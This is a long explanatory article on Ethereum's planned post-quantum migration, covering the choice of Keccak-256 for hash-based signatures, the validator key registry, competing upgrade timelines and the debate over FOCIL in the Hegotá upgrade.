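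BLAKE2 has three more rounds than BLAKE3 and a somewhat longer record, and would probably be faster to prove than Keccak. If proving time is proportional to the number of rounds, one M4 Max core could prove roughly 57,000 BLAKE2s runs a second. But BLAKE2's record is much thinner than Keccak's or SHA-256's, and there are eight versions to choose from, according to the security blog ImperialViolet (2017). Apart from BLAKE3, Poseidon has the shortest record of serious attempts to break it, and its speed advantage had largely disappeared before the comparison.

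### What existing code saves

Ethereum's clients already contain Keccak-256 and SHA-256, so choosing either for signatures would spare client teams from adding and maintaining a third general-purpose hash function. This is an advantage over BLAKE2, BLAKE3 and Poseidon, but it doesn't help to decide between Keccak and SHA-256.

The Foundation also ruled out SHA3-256, the official standard, which differs from Keccak-256 only in its padding. Cryptured reports that the Foundation wanted to avoid two almost identical functions in the protocol. A developer who called the wrong one would get a valid-looking hash that other clients would reject.

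Smart contracts benefit most directly from Keccak-256, which is a basic instruction in Ethereum's virtual machine. It costs 30 gas plus 6 for every 32 bytes, so hashing two fingerprints together costs 42 gas. A contract has to call SHA-256 as a separate built-in program. *Hash Function Decision* put the charge for the call alone at 700 gas. An upgrade in 2021 reduced it to 100, but Keccak is still much cheaper.

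The argument is less clear for the rest of the system. Clients already include BLAKE2b's compression function, which Ethereum added in 2019 for smart contracts, and an older hash called RIPEMD-160. They could add another hash function, and the extra code would be small next to leanVM. Existing Keccak code also can't produce proofs, so leanVM needs new code that expresses each step of the permutation as equations. A missing equation could let a dishonest prover make up a hash.

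Even there, the established functions, Keccak and SHA-256, have an advantage over the newer ones, because other projects are doing similar work. In August, *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) announced computer-checked proofs that the equations for both functions in OpenVM, another proof-producing virtual machine, were correct for every input. leanVM would need its own proofs, but its developers could learn from these.

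Other networks may choose a different hash function by the same reasoning. Rothblum expects Bitcoin to choose signatures based on SHA-256, which it already relies on.

### If speed counted for more

BLAKE3 would win a contest based on proving speed. Faster proofs would help the computers that combine votes, which must finish within a fixed time. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal gives combining votes its own role in the network because the work takes much more computation than adding BLS signatures. If only expensive machines can do it, fewer people will, and those few will have more power to leave votes out.

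LambdaClass' *ethlambda* describes how slow aggregation caused the company's node to miss slots on a test network after a change gave aggregators more work. LambdaClass solved the problem by separating aggregation from the node's most urgent tasks and compiling the software for the specific processor it ran on. These changes made aggregation about three times faster, a gain close to BLAKE3's lead over Keccak in signatures. Better software can sometimes make up for a slower hash, but not for BLAKE3's shorter record of withstanding attacks.

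BLAKE3's advantage is also smaller outside proofs. Its designers reported that it was faster than SHA-256 on inputs of every length, but they hashed one message at a time. *BLAKE3 slower than SHA-256 for small inputs*, a post on the forum of the rival network Solana, found that SHA-256 could be faster on short messages when one processor core handled many at once. Ethereum's trees and hash chains also involve many short inputs.

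Keccak also has faster versions, such as the 12-round TurboSHAKE, which should take about half as much work to prove. Based on the November figures, a prover could handle about a million runs a second, or 136 million bytes, almost the same amount of data as with BLAKE3. The existing research on Keccak's rounds would still apply, but Ethereum would give up half of the rounds. zkSecurity compares this to what BLAKE2's designers did with BLAKE.

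In October, *MiniSHAKE* (Van Keer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a still smaller version, with an 800-bit state and 12 rounds, for programs that hash many very short messages. Keccak's original designers are among the co-authors. Each run processes half as many bits for half as many rounds, so it should take about a quarter of the work of the full permutation, which would suit validator signatures well. However, cryptographers have studied the 800-bit permutation less than the 1,600-bit one, and AI-assisted collision attacks have already reached six rounds of it, half the number MiniSHAKE uses. Ethereum would also have to add either version as a new function, which would weaken the argument from existing code.

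Keccak is slower, so Ethereum needs more computers to combine votes, but this doesn't make the design unworkable. Keccak's 500,000 runs a second exceed the 374,000 hashes a second that Ivezic calculated for all validator signatures, though that figure excludes the other work in the proof.

### One hash for everything

The Foundation acknowledges that the main danger of its plan is that if the hash function breaks, "everything else is broken". Signatures, blob commitments, proofs and the record of balances would all rely on Keccak. Today, a fast attack on elliptic curves would let thieves forge signatures, but the hashes of Ethereum's past records would still be sound, and developers could use them to agree on what each account held before the attack. A severe break of Keccak could make those hashes unreliable too.

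Using different hash functions for different jobs would limit the damage from any one break, but would make it more likely that at least one breaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two hash functions has an independent 1% chance of being broken over the next few decades. If Ethereum uses one of them for everything, the chance of a break is 1%. If it uses one for validators and the other for accounts, the chance that at least one breaks is almost 2%, and either break would be a disaster.

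The best argument for using a single function is that Ethereum already depends on Keccak for its addresses and balances, so a second hash for signatures would add a risk without removing the risk from Keccak. This argument is weaker if a future attack breaks Keccak only partly. For example, an attack that found collisions but not preimages might break the commitments but leave most signatures safe, whichever function the signatures used.

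Real protection would come from requiring an attacker to break two functions at once. In the example, the chance that both fail is only 0.01%, though a new AI method that worked against many hash functions would raise it. A Merkle tree could store a Keccak fingerprint and a BLAKE3 fingerprint side by side, so an attacker would need a collision in both to change the data unnoticed. Each entry would take 64 bytes instead of 32. Joining two entries would take one Keccak run and two BLAKE3 runs, which at Flock's speeds would cut the number of joins proved per second by about 43%. That is a large slowdown, but some data may be valuable enough to justify it.

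The choice of Keccak has attracted little public debate. In early December, the cryptography section of ethresear.ch, Ethereum's research forum, listed no thread about the recommendation. A September post on which hash should follow Poseidon had 480 views and no replies, while an August thread titled "Poseidon hash for Ethereum is NOT secure!" had 15 replies. The lack of debate may mean that researchers find Keccak uncontroversial, but it also means that few outsiders have publicly tested the Foundation's reasoning.

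Older criticism of SHA-3 was mostly about speed. A 2017 ImperialViolet post argued that SHA-3 was not the faster replacement for SHA-2 that the world might eventually want. The cryptographer David Wong defended SHA-3 as the safe default for people who know little about cryptography, and suggested SHAKE or BLAKE for those who care about speed. Ethereum's researchers know cryptography well and care about speed, but they chose Keccak-256, the cautious option, because a mistake would be so hard to reverse.

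## What must happen before Ethereum uses it

Keccak-256 will replace elliptic curves in Ethereum only if the core developers agree to each change, client teams build it and node operators install it. Developers bundle such changes into network-wide upgrades. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was due in December 2026, and the post-quantum work starts with the one after it, Hegotá. Later upgrades have only the placeholder names I*, J*, K* and L*.

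In early December, none of the parts was in the live protocol. Developers were running some on test networks, and others existed only as designs.

| Part | What exists | What is only proposed | Planned upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator key registry | A published design | The registry itself and its final hash function | I* |
| Validator signatures and leanVM | Code, speed tests and a first test network | A production version with Keccak-256 | Basic version in J*, full version in L* |
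| Account signatures | Contracts that check hash-based signatures | Transactions that need no elliptic-curve key | Hegotá, then J* |
| Blob commitments | A measured prototype and a partial security proof | A Keccak-256 version and its use by nodes | J* |
| Consensus-layer records | SHA-256, as today | A gradual move to Keccak-256 | Not in the September plan |

### From designs to working parts

The registry would let validators record new keys long before they use them. According to The Defiant's *Ethereum Researchers Lay Out Post-Quantum Key Registry as First Concrete Migration Step*, each validator would submit its XMSS key and prove that it holds the matching secret. It could authorise the entry with its current BLS key or from its withdrawal address, the account that receives its ether when it leaves. At the proposed limit of 16 entries per block, registering a million validators would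 take at least about nine days. Coratger and colleagues expect the switch to the new signatures to come several upgrades later. Validators would keep signing with BLS until then. As BLS neared retirement, those that still had not registered would gradually lose part of their deposits.

The registry has to open while the old keys are still secure. Otherwise, an attacker who could compute a validator's BLS key could register a replacement and control the validator after the switch. If BLS12-381 could become insecure as soon as Vitalik Buterin suggested on 6 December, the registry is more urgent than its preparatory role implies. But developers have to choose a hash function before it can open.

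The signatures and leanVM are further along. About ten client teams work from a shared specification that also runs as a Python program. Basis Desk reported in late November that testing had begun on a first consensus-layer test network. As of August 2026, the aim was to have leanVM ready for production in 2027 and in wider use in 2028. Developers still have to measure how many complete signatures a Keccak-256 version can handle.

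Ethereum also uses validators' BLS signatures to generate the random numbers that select block proposers. Each key has only one valid BLS signature for a given message, so a validator cannot try several and publish the one that suits it. A validator could do this with leanXMSS, because signers mix in a random value of their own. "RANDAO Breaks at L*", an August post on Ethereum Research, suggests another way to generate the random numbers. Nodes also use elliptic curves to set up encrypted connections with each other, and another post explores a post-quantum alternative.

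For accounts, programmers have already written contracts that check hash-based signatures with Keccak-256, and *SPHINCS minus* includes a formal proof of some of this code. However, a wallet that runs as a contract cannot start a transaction. An ordinary account, which has an elliptic-curve key, must send the transaction and pay the network's fee. The Frame Transactions proposal (EIP-8141) would remove this dependence by letting each account set its own rules for signing and paying. The Foundation wants it in the Hegotá upgrade and plans to add built-in support for leanSPHINCS, a hash-based scheme, in J*.

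Blob commitments have moved up the schedule. The Foundation's post-quantum team originally placed them in M*, the upgrade after L*, but the September plan puts sampling with leanDA in J*.

Moving consensus-layer records from SHA-256 to Keccak-256 is the least urgent change because SHA-256 is not at risk. However, the move would break contracts that some staking pools and bridges use to check these records by recomputing SHA-256 hashes. A gradual move would give their operators time to adapt.

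### Competing dates

The people involved have proposed dates up to two years apart, and the dates do not all cover the same work.

| Source | Target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Foundation, September 2026 | December 2029 | Consensus, execution and data |
| Justin Drake, early November | December 2028 | The protocol, but not the migration of wallets |
| Ethlabs, 11 November | 2027 | Consensus, and a post-quantum option for every account |
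| EconoTimes' report on Drake, 1 December | Mid-2028 | Ethereum's post-quantum and AI-resistant upgrades |

The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) explains the 2029 target. The Foundation's researchers plan for a dangerous quantum computer as early as 2030, which they call a "deliberately aggressive assumption". Full protection would arrive in L*, the fifth upgrade after Glamsterdam. To release L* by December 2029, developers would have to ship an upgrade every 7.2 months.

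They have not kept up that pace before. The five upgrades after the Merge of September 2022, including Glamsterdam if it arrives on time, took 51 months, or about ten months each. At that rate L* would arrive in early 2031. The Foundation therefore has a fallback, J*, the third upgrade after Glamsterdam, which would be ready by mid-2029 at the same rate. It would keep the network running after a quantum attack became possible, but with weaker guarantees that researchers are still defining. Full economic finality, which makes reversing an old block ruinously expensive, would wait for post-quantum votes. The Foundation may also swap K* and L* to bring those votes forward by one upgrade.

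*Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Drake put the end of the protocol's transition at December 2028, a year ahead of the roadmap. With the same five upgrades, developers would have to ship one every 4.8 months. The mid-2028 target in *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (EconoTimes, 2026) would leave about 3.6 months for each. Developers would probably have to combine steps or drop other features.

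Accounts of the Foundation's deadline also conflict. According to Basis Desk's summary of the 23 November announcement, the Foundation kept 2029 as its internal deadline and promised a formal review in January. But Ethlabs wrote that the Foundation had already moved its target to 2028. Until the January review, Drake's dates are better read as one researcher's proposals.

Ethlabs' pqai27, the most ambitious of the plans, has two stages. Ethereum would be "pqai-ready" once validators used post-quantum signatures and every account owner had a practical way to use them, which Ethlabs wants in 2027. The longer-term goal, "pqai-scaled", is to restore high capacity with the new cryptography. The proposal also calls for client software that can withstand attackers with advanced AI, and cites an unreleased OpenAI model that found and patched about 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux, according to Basis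 Desk.

It makes sense to put capacity second, because a slow network is better than one whose votes an attacker can forge. But the first stage includes much of the hardest work. Even with an upgrade every 7.2 months, Hegotá would arrive in summer 2027 and I*, which includes the key registry, in early 2028. To be pqai-ready in 2027, Ethereum would have to register every validator's key and switch signatures before the registry is due to open under the Foundation's plan.

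### The dispute over Hegotá

Ethlabs' answer is to make room in Hegotá. It withdrew its own quick-slots proposal and asked developers to reconsider another feature, FOCIL.

Quick slots would shorten the 12-second interval between Ethereum blocks. Users would wait less time for a transaction to enter a block, and prices on Ethereum's exchanges could respond faster to events elsewhere. The main drawback is that nodes would have less time to pass blocks around and vote on them. Aggregators would also have less time to prove signatures, which is already a concern because Keccak-256 is slow to prove.

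When Ethlabs withdrew quick slots, it gave up a feature whose prospects were already uncertain. *EIP-8081*, the official list for Hegotá, had it only as "considered for inclusion", a step short of being scheduled. In September the Foundation wrote that its appetite for more consensus-layer features was "close to zero" unless they directly supported post-quantum work. The withdrawal also freed Ethlabs staff for pqai27.

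FOCIL, or Fork-Choice Enforced Inclusion Lists, is much harder to set aside. Specialised builders assemble most of Ethereum's blocks and can choose to leave out transactions. Under FOCIL, several validators would each list waiting transactions they had seen. If a builder left out a listed transaction that would have fit, other validators would refuse to vote for the block.

Thiery and Song, who support FOCIL, argue in *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá* (2025) that it would get any valid transaction into a block promptly, whatever a few powerful intermediaries wanted. The Foundation agreed. It rated FOCIL and Frame Transactions as "must-ship" and would adjust the schedule around them, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026). By then, developers had scheduled both for Hegotá. Some of the Foundation's planned privacy features also rely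 on FOCIL to protect private transactions from censorship.

FOCIL could also help with the migration. An owner has to get a transaction into a block to replace an old key, and a builder who refused to include it could leave the account exposed.

Ethlabs thought FOCIL should stay only if the 2027 date remained achievable, though it did not argue that censorship is unimportant. It warned of possible delays and questioned whether FOCIL would work with EIP-8288's combined signatures and with a post-quantum version of Ethereum's voting system. Without FOCIL, developers could also ship Frame Transactions sooner.

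The shortage of specialists makes this a real conflict. Thomas Thiery, for instance, co-wrote both the case for FOCIL and the design of the validator key registry. The Foundation acknowledged in September that every extra consensus-layer feature takes time from the researchers and client developers who must prepare I* and J*. It still kept FOCIL because it did not want to trade one of Ethereum's basic guarantees for another.

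In *Hegotá is for Hardness*, the team behind Geth, Ethereum's most widely used execution client, wanted the Hegotá upgrade to favour security over greater capacity. Two of the team's highest-ranked features would help accounts retire their old keys. Consensys wants Teku and Besu to become pqai-ready during Hegotá, but expects to build whatever the wider community chooses.

Two days after Ethlabs published pqai27, co-founder Barnabé Monnot described it as Ethlabs' own position. EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026) reported that developers had not agreed to make it the network's priority. The Foundation, which had called FOCIL essential eleven weeks earlier, then moved closer to Ethlabs on 23 November, when it announced that developers would use the remaining calls of 2026 to discuss which competing features to remove from upcoming upgrades.

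### What account owners would have to do

Owners of ordinary accounts do not need to do anything yet. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says their funds are safe and wallet software will guide them through the change. Consensys is already preparing Besu to work with MetaMask, its widely used wallet, on post-quantum signatures.

When the tools are ready, an owner would generate a new key and use the old one to authorise the change. *Migration Strategies for EOAs under the Quantum Threat* compares several ways to do this. Building a new signature scheme directly into Ethereum is the easiest to understand, but it takes longer to introduce and can change how the network derives addresses. Frame Transactions could let owners keep their address and change only the rules that control it. This matters to anyone whose address holds tokens, loans or permissions in many applications.

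An account that adds a new key must also disable the old one, or a thief could still use it. An ordinary account can already run a smart contract's code, but its elliptic-curve key still has full control of the account. One of the two proposals that the Geth team ranked highly would let such an account become a full contract account. The other would stop contracts from accepting the old key's signatures through ecrecover, Ethereum's built-in signature check. Many token contracts use ecrecover to approve withdrawals, so without this change a thief might still be able to take an owner's tokens after the migration.

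Exchanges, bridges and other companies have more to do, because one of their keys may control large sums or an application's code. The Foundation's post-quantum team ranks user accounts as the largest pool of value at risk, followed by these operational keys. It puts validators' keys last because they do not directly hold assets. Even if the protocol is ready by 2029, the team expects migrating accounts to take several more years.

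Changing keys does not protect money that depends on another application's cryptography. The Foundation's warning about the BN254 curve applies to RAILGUN, Privacy Pools and Tornado Cash, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026). The Foundation advised RAILGUN and Privacy Pools users to follow the guidance of the application they use.

Some owners will never migrate, because they have died, lost their keys or forgotten the account. The Foundation's team estimates that this puts about 0.1% of ether at risk, compared with roughly 5% of bitcoin. That is about 120,000 ether, worth around $190 million at early December prices. Dormant accounts that have never sent a transaction are safer, since their public keys are hidden behind a hash.

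The team describes two choices for the exposed accounts. The community could do nothing and let whoever first broke the keys take the ether, or it could freeze the accounts, which would stop thieves but also lock out an owner who returned years later. Doing nothing is more acceptable for Ethereum than for Bitcoin because the amount at stake is small. But the estimate counts only ether that its owners have probably abandoned. Far more would be exposed if an attack came before most active owners had migrated.

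In 2024 Buterin outlined an emergency compromise in which the network could freeze vulnerable accounts and let owners unlock them with a hash-based proof that they know their wallet's secret words. Many wallets derive their private keys by hashing these words, so an attacker who computes a private key still does not know the words. This would not help people who have lost the words or whose wallets never used them.

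### The state of play in early December

Drake's language became more urgent during the autumn. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) reported his October prediction that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography within months. By 3 December he was describing a "cryptographic war mode". *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reported that Drake wanted the industry, especially large custodians, bridge operators and developers, to prepare for every outcome. "War mode" is not a setting in Ethereum's software, and the phrase did not change the upgrade schedule.

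Three days later, the Foundation redirected its own resources to the migration. But that evening, EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported that neither the successor to BLS nor the deadline for replacing it had been decided. Core developers had not adopted Keccak-256 for signatures or accepted pqai27's date.

Other networks have announced earlier dates. According to Baird, Zcash's developers aimed to introduce quantum-resistant signatures in December 2026. BNB Chain planned to start deploying its changes on a test network in January, and Solana aimed to secure users' assets by March 2027.

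These dates mark different milestones, so they do not show that Ethereum is years behind. Solana's target covers protecting assets, while the Foundation's also covers validators and blob data. Ethereum's closest equivalent to Solana's target is the new account option in Hegotá. BNB Chain's date marks the start of testing, and Ethereum's consensus developers had already started their own. Still, if Solana meets its target, its users will have post-quantum protection before Hegotá arrives.

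### Moving late or moving too fast

*Quantum computing and blockchains*, from a16z crypto's research arm, argues that people often overstate how soon a dangerous quantum computer will exist and overlook the downsides of moving too early. In its view, encryption is urgent, but blockchains have more time to get their signatures right.

This is a good argument against panic about quantum computers, but it depends on having some warning. An AI-discovered attack that ran on ordinary computers might come without any. The Foundation's September plan has a similar weakness. The Foundation promised to reassess the 2029 target in January 2027 based on quantum progress, but by December the more pressing question was what AI companies had found.

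Rushing could also cause the disaster developers want to prevent, if a flaw in leanVM let an attacker forge votes. The Foundation's team warned early in 2026 that deploying immature cryptography in a hurry can create more risk than it removes. It has a $20 million project to formally verify critical cryptographic components, and wants validators' new cryptography tested at length before anyone depends on it.

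Developers can introduce the parts at different speeds because their risks differ. A fault in an optional account scheme would harm only the people who adopted it. Opening the registry would not change how validators vote, although a mistake in authorising keys could cause trouble later. Both could reasonably come early. The switch from BLS to leanVM affects every validator at once, so it deserves the most testing.

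Developers could reduce the danger with a temporary hybrid that counts a vote only if it passes both the BLS check and the new one. Nodes would have to handle both, and a bug that rejected valid votes could still stop finality. But the network could recover from that more easily than from accepting forged votes. Developers would also learn how leanVM behaves on the live network before they had to rely on it alone.
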